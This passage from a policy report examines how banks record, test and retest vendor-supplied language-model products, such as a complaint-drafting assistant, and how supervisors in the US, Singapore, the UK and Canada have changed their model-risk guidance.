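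Hosts can alter a model's answers without changing its weights. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular software packages for serving models, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same, and compared the results with those from a standard reference package. Most scores moved by a few points or less, but one model's score on school maths problems ranged from 61.87% to 78.47%. The same model's resistance to prompts designed to get round its safety training varied by 8.9 points. The ranking of the models was steadier, matching the reference package's in 19 of 20 combinations of package and test. This is further evidence that upstream tests are better for choosing a model than for approving a product.

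A hosted model's behaviour can change even under a fixed version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one such model's answers in June and August. One measure of bias halved while a closely related one did not change, and the model began refusing two questions it used to answer. An overall score could have missed these changes. Names that a supplier can redirect are riskier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through such a name twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

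Most drift is smaller. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same political questions repeatedly. Over 25 days, most chatbots' scores changed less than scores differed between chatbots on a single day. A bank's old tests therefore remain more useful if it keeps the same model than if it switches, provided it can detect when that model drifts more than most.

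### Instructions, documents and chains

Small changes to a wrapper can also alter results. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that changing only the date in the standing instructions moved accuracy by up to 14% on maths problems and up to 6% on multiple-choice questions. Rewording the instructions had an effect of about the same size. Many products add the current date to their instructions, so a bank that treated any change to the instructions as a new model would have a new model every day.

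Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from how the tests are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) showed that rigid marking rules often reject correct answers because of their format. With a fixed marking rule, one model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording of the prompt. The range shrank to 17 points when another language model marked the answers. Validators should check how a test is marked before they attribute the variation to the model.

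Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. *FinForesight* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two different wrappers, on forecasting questions about Chinese, US and Hong Kong markets. Rewording a question without changing its meaning led to a materially different prediction 17% to 24% of the time, yet the average score hardly moved because gains and losses offset each other. A stable average is reassuring when ranking forecasting systems, but much less so for a customer whose reply depends on how she phrased her letter.

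Changes that help one model can hurt another. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about Indian financial regulation, including some on whether passages contradicted each other. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut one model's accuracy on the contradiction questions from 98.4% to 85.5% and raised another's by 3.2 points. If the complaints vendor moves to a new base model, instructions tuned for the old one may not suit the new one.

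The effect of documents is harder to judge from experiments on models alone. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists updates to search software and document collections among the changes that can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code. If the bank raises a fee but the old schedule stays in the document store, the assistant may quote the old fee, and no test of the base model could have revealed the error.

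In a chain, improving one part can make the whole product worse. Suppose the drafting model misstates a fee in 4% of replies and the checking model catches three-quarters of these mistakes. The bank's staff then receive a wrong draft 1% of the time. The vendor switches to a drafting model that misstates the fee in only 3% of replies, but its mistakes are more plausible and the checker catches just a third of them. Staff now receive a wrong draft 2% of the time, twice as often as before. Tests of the drafting model alone would show only that it had improved.

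### When to retest

A bank can use the developer's tests to choose or reject a base model, but it should approve a product only on tests of that product. After the first approval, how much the bank retests should depend on what changed and what could plausibly go wrong as a result. For the complaints assistant, this might mean the following.

| What changed | What the bank can keep | What it should rerun |
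|---|---|---|
| Base model version | The test questions, but none of the results | Everything |
| Fine-tuning or adapter | Task-specific tests of the base model, as evidence that it was a sensible choice | Reply quality, refusals, and questions unrelated to complaints |
| Host, compression or serving software | Rough comparisons between models | A sample of letters and refusals; everything if the results differ |
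| Standing instructions | Tests of the model without its wrapper | The rules that the instructions enforce, plus a sample of ordinary letters |
| Fee schedule | Tests of tone and refusals | Letters about the changed fees |
| Checking model or order of steps | Tests of the drafting model on its own | The whole chain |
| Today's date | Everything, if validators tried several dates the first time | Nothing |

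A change reported by the vendor should trigger the relevant row. The bank also needs a trigger for changes that nobody reports, and an annual review is too slow to catch them. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models on one scientific task for 18 months and found that a single endpoint change shifted the error sharply within a day.

Frequent checks can be cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that hourly monitoring with their method would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method works only where the host reveals word probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace did. It also had trouble detecting small changes made with adapters, which the complaints vendor would be likely to update. Checks that need only the text of the answers are improving. *API-TAIL* kept false alarms within its limit at all 26 honest endpoints in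 its trial, and detected a host that swapped in another model for one request in ten. The bank should run a proper retest when a change is detected, because none of these methods measures whether its letters have got worse.

The bank could also run a fixed set of old complaints every week and group the results by what could go wrong: false promises of refunds, misstated fees, missed deadlines, letters from customers in distress. A small trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) supports grouping the results this way. When researchers moved programming tasks between versions of Anthropic's Claude, database and login functions remained stable but tasks that required a strict output format often broke, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

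Detecting a change in the rate of rare mistakes takes a large sample. If the share of wrong replies doubles from 1% to 2%, a validator who tests 1,000 letters before the change and another 1,000 after it should expect to find about 10 errors and then about 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 15, so it would be weak evidence of a real change. With 3,000 letters each time, chance would produce the same proportional gap only about once in 700. Using the same letters both times also helps, because the validator can compare the replies one by one and see which letters got a wrong reply only after the change. To make this comparison, the bank has to save the assistant's replies each time it validates the product, since the vendor may have switched off the old version by the next validation.

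## What have supervisors and surveys found inside banks?

A retesting plan works only if the bank's inventory lists the assistant and describes it correctly. Supervisors and trade publications have begun asking banks what they record, and most of the public evidence is what banks report about themselves.

A model may be missing from the inventory. An entry may be out of date because the model has changed. Or an entry may be current but describe the wrong thing, for instance by naming a vendor's product when the risk comes from the base model. Missing entries are the hardest to study, because a bank cannot report a model it does not know it has.

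### Singapore's review of AI inventories

The most detailed public account is *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (December 2024), published by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. It reports what MAS observed in mid-2024 when it reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of AI models. The review informed MAS's 2026 guidelines. MAS did not say how many banks it reviewed, so "most banks" could mean five out of eight or twenty out of thirty. MAS was also collecting good practices for other firms to copy, so the paper is a poor guide to how often banks get things wrong.

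Most of the banks kept a formal inventory of their AI. They typically put AI models in the ordinary model inventory and marked them with tags or extra fields. Entries generally gave the model's purpose, approved scope, type, output, status and risk rating, any policy exceptions, and the names of owners, users, developers and validators, and much of this information would suit a credit scorecard equally well.

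Some fields were better suited to foundation models. Entries generally recorded what each model depended on and what depended on it, and a few banks used their inventories to look for risks that several systems shared. For third-party AI, an entry might also give the provider, the model version, the endpoint and details from the developer. MAS wrote only that banks "may" include these, so it is unclear how many did. Even these fields might not be enough. For the complaints assistant, the bank would naturally enter the software vendor as the provider and the vendor's release number as the version, so the entry would look complete without identifying the base model.

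One bank built an inventory of AI use cases that drew on its AI model inventory and its other records of data, technology and operational controls. Staff could look up a use and see which models and other assets it relied on, which a plain list of uses would not show. However, any mistakes in those records would carry over into the combined inventory.

Banks also had to decide what counted as AI. Most extended the definitions in their model risk policies, and the model risk team often had the final say. Some banks told MAS that they looked for uncertainty in a model's outputs. A letter-drafting assistant easily meets that test, although it fits the 2011 US definition of a model poorly.

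These banks were at an early stage of using generative AI. They mostly used it to help staff and did not let it deal with customers directly. They relied mainly on models that outside companies had trained, and might not know what data those companies had used or how thoroughly they had tested the models.

The more advanced banks tested generative AI at three levels: the model by itself, often using published results; the model on the bank's own tasks; and the whole system, which might contain several models. MAS gave the example of a model that summarises ordinary text well but may do worse on complaints sent to a bank, because it has probably never seen such letters and they refer to the bank's own services. MAS therefore thought the bank would need test cases from its own records, or expert-written summaries for comparison. This advice is consistent with the experiments on fine-tuning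 and wrappers.

For third-party AI, MAS described banks as "exploring" extra testing, backup systems and new contract terms, such as a right to audit the supplier. That suggests many had not yet adopted these measures.

### Who took part in the later surveys

Most of the later public evidence comes from surveys. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* in 2024 and a new edition in October 2026. Risk.net also asked about generative AI in *Model Risk Benchmarking*, its 2026 study of 44 banks, which supplied the inventory sizes given earlier. Risk.net and Moody's, a credit rating and software company, separately surveyed 79 model risk leaders, and Moody's summarised the answers in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*. The European Central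 Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held 13 workshops with banks and published lessons from them in November 2025.

| Source | Who took part | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 financial firms, including 50 UK banks | Questionnaire | Firms judged their own understanding |
| Bank of England, 2026 | 196 financial firms, of which 105 completed the full survey | Questionnaire | Results mix banks with insurers, investment firms and others |
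| ECB | Banks using AI for credit or fraud | Workshops | Says little about language models |
| *Model Risk Benchmarking* | 44 banks | Survey | Not every bank answered every question |
| Moody's | 79 model risk leaders | Survey and follow-up interviews | Moody's sells inventory software |

Risk.net's headlines and some opening findings are free to read, but the charts and most of the analysis are for subscribers only. The free part usually gives the share of banks that chose an answer, but not the exact question or a breakdown by bank size. ORX, a membership body for risk managers, also asked more than 30 financial institutions about AI governance, including their inventories, for *Operationalising AI risk governance* (2026). Only members and subscribers can read the findings.

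### Missing entries

A bank can acquire AI without deciding to, for example when a supplier adds a language model to software the bank already uses. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, firms expected "embedded or 'hidden' models" to be among the three fastest-growing risks over the next three years, along with dependence on third parties and model complexity.

Some of the banks MAS reviewed were sending suppliers questionnaires to find out whether their products contained AI. Some were also considering contract terms that would require suppliers to notify them or get their agreement before adding AI. Banks that send these questionnaires presumably do not trust their inventories to be complete.

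AI has also spread to departments that have little experience of registering models. In a February 2026 speech, Pedro Machado of the ECB described banks using it for IT support, contract reviews and customer service, and said it was no longer confined to specialist modelling teams. More than 85% of the large banks the ECB supervises now use AI, according to a summary of the speech by the consultancy iason (2026). Unlike a quantitative analyst who builds a scorecard, a lawyer who subscribes to a contract-review service may not think of it as a model that belongs in the inventory.

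Every bank in the Moody's survey reported having more models than two years earlier, and 17% of investment banks reported an increase of more than 50%. Many banks still had fewer than 50 models, while about a fifth of commercial banks had more than 1,000. Moody's thinks keeping an accurate view of the whole firm becomes harder as inventories grow, and reports that many banks are replacing periodic stocktakes with continuous searches for models. Moody's has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although the difficulty is plausible.

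But an inventory can grow because a bank is using more models or because it is finding more of those it already had, and its length doesn't show which. Moody's notes that regulators have brought more kinds of analytical tool within the scope of model risk management, which would lengthen inventories even if banks built nothing new. A short inventory is ambiguous too. The banks with the smallest inventories in *Model Risk Benchmarking* include an occasional "superregional", a large US bank that operates across several states. Such a bank may define models narrowly, or it may have missed some.

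Almost half of the UK firms surveyed in 2026 reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The survey's percentages of systems therefore depend heavily on how those ten firms counted.

None of these sources estimates what share of models is missing from inventories. A bank could estimate its own share by randomly sampling its software suppliers, finding out which of their products use AI, and checking how many of those products appear in the inventory. If 12 of 40 AI products had no entry, the bank would have good reason to look further, although a sample of that size would give only a rough rate. Internal auditors may already make such checks, but their results normally stay inside the bank.

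### Stale entries

A small number of the banks in Singapore kept their AI inventories in spreadsheets, which MAS thought more likely to contain outdated records. Most used dedicated software, which could track approvals and unresolved problems automatically. Although software can remind an owner that a review is due, it cannot record a change that the supplier never announced, so an entry for a hosted model may go out of date even when everyone at the bank follows the procedure.

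One way to catch this is to log what staff or software send to a model and what it returns, so that the bank can compare answers from before and after a suspected change. In *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a third of banks kept no logs for their generative models. Only one, a specialist European lender, recorded and reviewed all the prompts and outputs from its models in production, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. About half of the banks kept logs but used them mainly for audits or for investigating past problems. These included three of the global systemically important banks, or "G-Sibs", whose failure could endanger the wider financial system.

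This is probably the strongest public evidence that banks are not monitoring generative models closely, but the headline figure may overstate the problem. Some of the banks without logs may run only small pilots, or may avoid keeping prompts because they contain customers' personal data. Suppliers may hold logs that the bank can request. Logs are still useful if staff consult them only after an incident. If a customer complained that the assistant had misstated a fee, the bank could find the draft and check whether other customers had received the same mistake. Without logs, it might have to search through the letters, and it could not see which instructions or documents the assistant had used to write them.

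The UK survey also suggests that firms are more likely to have an AI policy than to check how their systems behave. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire in 2026 had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Firms that reported monitoring may do it for only some of their systems. The Bank of England and the FCA presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not about the whole industry.

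Lack of staff may explain some of this. Model risk managers told Risk.net that they were getting more AI work without more resources, and banks also complained of excessive reviews of lower-risk models. If both complaints are fair, some banks could keep their AI entries more up to date by reviewing lower-risk models less often. Automation may also help, because it would make tests easier to rerun after a supplier's update. Almost a third of banks had automated part of their testing of generative models, according to Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. Few of them allow automated sign-off without human approval.

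### Entries that describe the wrong thing

Banks can list a third-party system and keep its entry current while knowing little about what is inside it. This lack of knowledge matters more as firms buy more of their AI. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated "high materiality", meaning the most consequential for the business or its customers, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

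Together, these figures imply that a third-party system in 2026 was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material. In 2024 the two were about equally likely. The regulators warned that different firms had answered each survey and that the scope had changed, so the trend is less certain than the 2026 figures. The surveys also seem to have counted different things, "use cases" in 2024 and "systems" in 2026, so a firm that uses one system for four purposes could report very different totals in the two surveys.

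Wraight reported that only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. An inventory entry based on these may accurately record the vendor's promises, but it is weak evidence of what the product does. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk management principles to vendor models. Overseeing systems that third parties provided or materially influenced was a difficulty for 49%, though many firms probably chose both.

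Nobody tested whether firms that claimed deep knowledge had it. Some firms may also have built a wrapper around another company's model and called the result an in-house system, so even the 77% may include firms that knew little about the base model. The Bank of England's 2024 survey asked about understanding differently. In it, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms mostly attributed the lack of full understanding to third-party models.

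The AI described at the ECB's workshops was more traditional. Most of the banks had built their own credit and fraud models, ran them on cloud companies' computers, and bought from third parties only selectively. Banks can check such models against later defaults or confirmed frauds, and they control the models even if they rent the computers, so an ordinary inventory entry can describe them well. The workshops are therefore weak evidence about an assistant that writes letters with someone else's language model.

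An entry can also name the wrong people, or too many. In 2024, 72% of UK firms held executives accountable for AI use cases, 64% held developers and data scientists accountable, and 57% business users. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. This may be sensible, since an executive can answer for a policy while a department head answers for how staff use a product. But somebody has to be able to switch off the complaints assistant if it starts promising refunds, and a list of three names doesn't identify that person.

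Some banks may also have more than one inventory. Most of the banks in *Model Risk Benchmarking* had set up AI governance committees, but ownership was fragmented, and banks were building controls for generative AI in parallel with model risk management. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes a disagreement over whether specialist model risk teams should handle AI or senior leaders should oversee it as a risk to the whole enterprise. The ECB has argued that AI is no longer only a model risk in the narrow sense. If both views exist inside one bank, the same assistant could appear in the model inventory and in an AI committee's register, with a different owner and risk rating in each. A central record of AI models might prevent this. The ECB's *Supervision Newsletter* reports that some banks keep one that draws on data sources the whole bank treats as authoritative.

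An inventory entry may also describe a safeguard that works less well than it appears to. The complaints assistant relies on an employee to read each draft, which the bank would probably record as "human review". WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks used tools to monitor whether such reviews of generative AI were effective. Four of the six global systemically important banks (G-Sibs) that answered did, as did two challengers (newer competitors to the established banks). They tracked, for example, how often reviewers detected errors or passed a case to someone more senior.

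If those six banks make up the one in five, only about 30 of the 44 banks answered the question, and one bank changing its answer would move the result by about three percentage points. The finding still matters for chains. When the vendor's new drafting model produced more wrong drafts, the effect on customers would have depended on how many of those drafts staff caught, and most banks apparently have no formal way to measure that.

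### What bank examiners are asking

US examiners can inspect a bank's records, which a survey cannot do, but they keep what they find confidential. In June 2026, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI during routine examinations (summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). Examiners asked about vendors, the vendors' subcontractors, contingency plans and whether AI systems could reach data they were not supposed to see. They also asked whether the bank could shut a system down, and whether vendors and subcontractors met the same governance and security standards as the bank.

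According to Reuters, the questions were meant only to help the regulators understand how banks use AI. The reports are therefore evidence of what examiners want to know, but not of how many banks had good answers. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that some financial regulators had already carried out examinations focused on AI.

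The complaints assistant shows how hard the question about subcontractors could be. If the vendor rents computers from a host, that host is a subcontractor, and the bank can ask the vendor to pass its requirements on to the host. The developer of the open-weight base model is not a subcontractor, because the vendor only downloaded the weights. The bank could therefore have a complete list of subcontractors that omits the company whose choices most affected how the assistant writes.

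By October the questions had become more specific. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported for Reuters, citing six unnamed people, that US regulators were asking whether banks used technology developed in China and whether they could control increasingly autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited human help. They also reported that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

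A bank that lists only its vendors could not reliably answer the question about Chinese technology. An American company may sell it a product built on a Chinese open-weight model, perhaps through another developer's fine-tuned version. The bank would need to know each product's base model, and so would the vendor. The gaps in Hugging Face's records of which models were built from which suggest that some vendors would struggle to identify the base model.

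A system is also easier to shut down if the inventory records what depends on it. If the bank turns off the complaints assistant, it needs enough staff to write the letters by hand and needs to know whether any other product uses the assistant's output. Many banks have no documented plan for the failure of even their "Tier 1" models, the ones they consider most important, according to *Model Risk Benchmarking*. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some participants expected changing AI providers to become harder as firms build agents into their core business.

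Those roundtables also help explain why banks have trouble getting the details they need. Participants reported that negotiations with AI providers were slow because some providers were unfamiliar with the rules financial firms must follow. Several suggested that the Bank of England could bring the two industries together to agree on minimum standards. Some thought the market would eventually produce such standards on its own, but that firms would lose opportunities while they waited.

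## How have bank supervisors changed their rules?

A bank's records depend partly on what its supervisor wants to see. Since 2023, supervisors in the US, UK, Canada and Singapore have issued new guidance on models or AI. They disagree about whether model rules should cover software that writes letters, what a bank should list, who should be responsible for each entry, and what a bank should find out about a model it buys.

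### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies narrowed the definition of a model. A model now has to be a "complex" quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The old definition didn't include the word "complex", and it also listed mathematical theories. The new one excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The invented credit scorecard probably still qualifies, because its points come from a statistical analysis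 of past borrowers, but a bank could argue that a sum of four numbers isn't complex.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. In 2011 it covered any harm from wrong or misused outputs. It now covers "adverse financial consequences", which fits a bad loan better than a letter that misleads a customer about her rights.

In 2011 the supervisors told banks to keep an inventory, but in 2026 they described keeping one as "common industry practice". They say an effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand the risks of its models, individually and together. They dropped the instructions to include recently retired models, to make one party responsible for the firm-wide list, and to give a variation of a model its own entry if it warrants its own validation. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and its 2021 handbook for examiners, which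 supplied most of the fields in the scorecard's entry. A bank can keep all those fields, but US supervisors no longer publish a list of what an entry should contain.

The 2011 guidance gave the model's owner ultimate accountability. The 2026 guidance no longer mentions an owner and refers instead to the individuals responsible for key activities, from development through validation to monitoring. This may be more realistic for a bought model, since no single person at the bank controls all those activities. It also makes it easier for a bank to name several people without saying who decides.

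The agencies kept the principle of effective challenge but loosened the rules on how banks organise it. They now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. They dropped the annual review, so the timing of validation can depend on what the model is for and how often it changes. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, if the bank limits the model's use or monitors the model more closely.

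The agencies' advice on bought models is closer to what they wrote in 2011. They acknowledged that banks widely use customised vendor products and may not receive the code, data or methods behind them. They still want the bank or an outside party to validate these products by understanding their design and development data, checking their results against what later happens, and evaluating any changes made to suit the bank. If this advice applied to the complaints assistant, the bank would have to ask about the base model's training data, and the vendor probably couldn't answer.

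All of this is advice, and the agencies stated that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. According to a footnote, they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. So an examiner should not criticise a bank merely for having a thin inventory. But if the bank lost a great deal of money on a model that nobody was checking, the thin inventory could presumably help to show why.

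### What the exclusion leaves out

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and AI agents from the guidance, but kept other kinds of AI in scope. They put the exclusion in a footnote and explained it in one sentence, describing these models as "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool that the guidance does not cover.

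The guidance therefore doesn't cover the complaints assistant, and wouldn't even without the footnote, because the assistant produces letters, not estimates. Other cases are less clear because the agencies set the guidance's scope by the kind of model, not the job it does. One of the assistant's four uses was sorting complaints by urgency. Suppose it gives each complaint a score from 0 to 100, and staff answer the highest scores first. The guidance applies if a small statistical model calculates the score, but apparently not if the vendor's language model writes it out, even though staff use the score in the same way and a mistake delays the same customer.

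Fine-tuning makes it even harder to tell which models count as generative. A vendor can take a foundation model that writes text and adapt it so that it can only output a score. The agencies did not define "generative", so a bank would have to decide whether the word refers to what the base model could do or what the adapted model does. Two banks that bought the same product could reasonably decide differently.

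Generative models can also come back into scope indirectly, through a chain. Suppose a lender uses a language model to extract a small company's debts from its accounts, then feeds them into an ordinary credit model. The credit model is in scope, and the agencies regard the quality of its inputs as part of its risk. Its validator therefore has good reason to check how often the language model misreads the accounts, even though the guidance does not cover the language model itself.

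The agencies' advice on combined risk would also be useful for the models they excluded. They want banks to consider how models depend on one another, and whether several rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. For example, if a bank builds its complaints assistant, contract-review service and internal search tool on the same base model, a flaw in that model could affect all three.

In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies commonly use such requests to gather views before deciding on new rules or guidance.

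### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued its own document, *Super Intelligence* (2026), as Bulletin 2026-54 to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The name is misleading, because writers on AI usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities, and cites a recent executive order for the change. The term therefore covers ordinary chatbots and programs that flag suspicious card payments.

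The OCC considers the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers other AI. The framework sets no supervisory expectations, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It concerns only the banks that the OCC supervises. US state examiners have had their own playbook since September 2026.

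Under the OCC's framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what a system is and is not designed for, who can use it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before first using the system and again after any material change. Its inventory may then link those limits to the system's ownership, origin, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements.

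For the complaints assistant, an entry along these lines might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Drafts replies to complaints about personal accounts | The bank |
| Not designed for | Mortgage disputes; letters from lawyers | The bank, with advice from the vendor |
| Who can use it | Complaints staff | The bank |
| Data it can reach | The customer's letter, the fee schedule and the complaints policy | The bank and the vendor |
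| Actions it can take | Writes drafts; cannot send them | The vendor, and the bank can check |
| Owner | Head of complaints | The bank |
| Provenance | The vendor's release, its fine-tuned weights, and the base model and its version | The vendor, as far as it knows |
| Monitoring | A weekly run of old complaints | The bank |
| Continuity | Staff write letters by hand | The bank |

The bank can fill in most of this itself, which it could not do with the scorecard's form. It can state what the assistant is for and who may use it without knowing how the base model was trained. The difficulty is now in the provenance field, where the bank could still enter only the vendor's name.

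The change also makes ownership easier to assign. Morrison Foerster describe a framework in which a bank may name accountable executives and "use-case owners", each of whom is responsible for one approved use of a system. The head of complaints can reasonably take responsibility for how the department uses the assistant, including whether to switch it off, but wouldn't be expected to explain its weights.

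The OCC suggests that banks classify risk by what could go wrong, how much the system can do by itself and how closely people oversee it. Risk need not depend on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This approach fits poorly with the April guidance, in which the kind of technology decides whether a system is covered at all. The payment agent might not have counted as a model even under the broader 2011 definition.

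The complaints assistant resembles the safer of those two systems because it only drafts. But its drafts go to customers, so a low rating would be justified only if staff reliably catch its mistakes. Few banks in the Risk.net study had tools to monitor whether staff do.

The OCC suggests that the older principles may still be instructive for developing, validating and monitoring these systems, but that banks may adapt how much, how often and how independently they test. It gives several reasons for adapting them, including that a system may change quickly, may give different answers to the same question, and may rely on models that a third party continually updates. The experiments on hosts and fine-tuning found largely the same problems. The OCC leaves banks to decide what to do about them.

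Nearly every suggestion in the framework uses the word "may". A bank that ignored all of them would break no rule. But its examiners will have read the framework, and Morrison Foerster advises banks that it gives insight into what examiners may consider. Many banks will probably treat it as a list of questions to prepare for.

### Singapore includes all AI

Singapore took the opposite approach to scope. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines that, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. A bank in Singapore doesn't have to decide whether a fine-tuned scoring model is still generative, because the guidelines cover it either way.

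Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. The board and senior management are responsible for the oversight, including how much risk the firm is willing to take.

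The inventory is part of the first stage. Under the draft that MAS published in November 2025, firms were to identify where they used AI and keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of "AI use cases, systems or models", as Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reported. Because of the "or", a bank could list the complaints assistant as one system, as four uses, or as the models inside it. Banks and MAS would not have to argue about which count is correct, but MAS might not be able to compare one bank's inventory with another's.

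In March 2026, MAS published a handbook and case studies to help firms work out the details. It developed them with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. One of the handbook's four parts covers finding out where a firm uses AI, judging how much each use matters, and building the inventory, according to *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

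The guidelines take effect in two steps. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The first step covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the life of an AI system and the skills and resources to run them. The inventory is part of risk management, so it is probably due a year before many of the controls. During that year, a bank could have a complete list of its AI but still be building the tests that would make the list useful. The order is still sensible, because a bank can't decide what to test until it knows what it has.

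MAS is clearer than the US agencies about who is responsible for models that banks buy. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will be accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The complaints assistant could involve three such companies: the developer that trained the base model, the host that runs it, and the vendor that sells the product. The bank will be accountable for the result even though it has a contract only with the vendor.

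This settles who answers to MAS, which may matter more to a customer than anything in the inventory. But it doesn't give the bank any new information. The guidelines don't require the developer to tell the bank about its training data, and MAS does not supervise developers. A bank that can't get this information can test the product more thoroughly, restrict what staff use it for, or buy something else.

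Like the US guidance, the MAS guidelines are not law. Breaching them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. The US agencies have said they will not criticise a bank for non-compliance alone. A bank in Singapore therefore has a stronger reason to keep its list complete.

Tan reported that MAS will consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance for agentic AI would be useful. So both countries' supervisors thought the technology was changing too fast for final rules, but MAS covered it anyway and plans to add detail, while the US agencies left it out until they know more.

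### The UK and Canada widen the definition

The UK and Canada kept the model as the unit of the inventory, but defined "model" broadly enough to include language models. The UK's principles are set out in SS1/23, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

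The PRA's definition of a model resembles the American one of 2011, except that it allows the output to be qualitative. A letter can therefore be a model's output, so the complaints assistant probably counts as a model. The PRA wants an inventory to record a model's intended use and compare it with its actual use. That comparison would reveal the employee who pastes in a mortgage dispute, if somebody checks what staff send to the assistant.

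SS1/23 also makes a senior manager responsible for the bank's whole model risk framework, and UK law lets regulators hold such managers personally to account. The PRA expects banks to satisfy themselves that the models they buy have been validated as strictly as their own. It also expects them to validate how they use each product and monitor it with their own results. With enough test letters, a bank could validate and monitor its use of the complaints assistant. Satisfying itself about the vendor's validation is much harder, because the vendor would need evidence about a base model that it only downloaded.

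Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods that process data to generate results, which do not have to be numbers. The guideline covers models from outside vendors as well as those a firm builds itself, and it calls for each model to have an owner.

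The broader definition gets the assistant onto the list, with someone answerable for it, but it has not solved the counting problem in either country. A bank in London could still enter the assistant as one model or as several, and could still give the vendor's version number while the host changed the weights.

| Guidance | When it applies | What a bank lists | Who answers | Models from others | Does it cover the complaints assistant? |
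|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Since April 2026 | Models that produce quantitative estimates | People responsible for each activity | Validate them, including any customisation | No |
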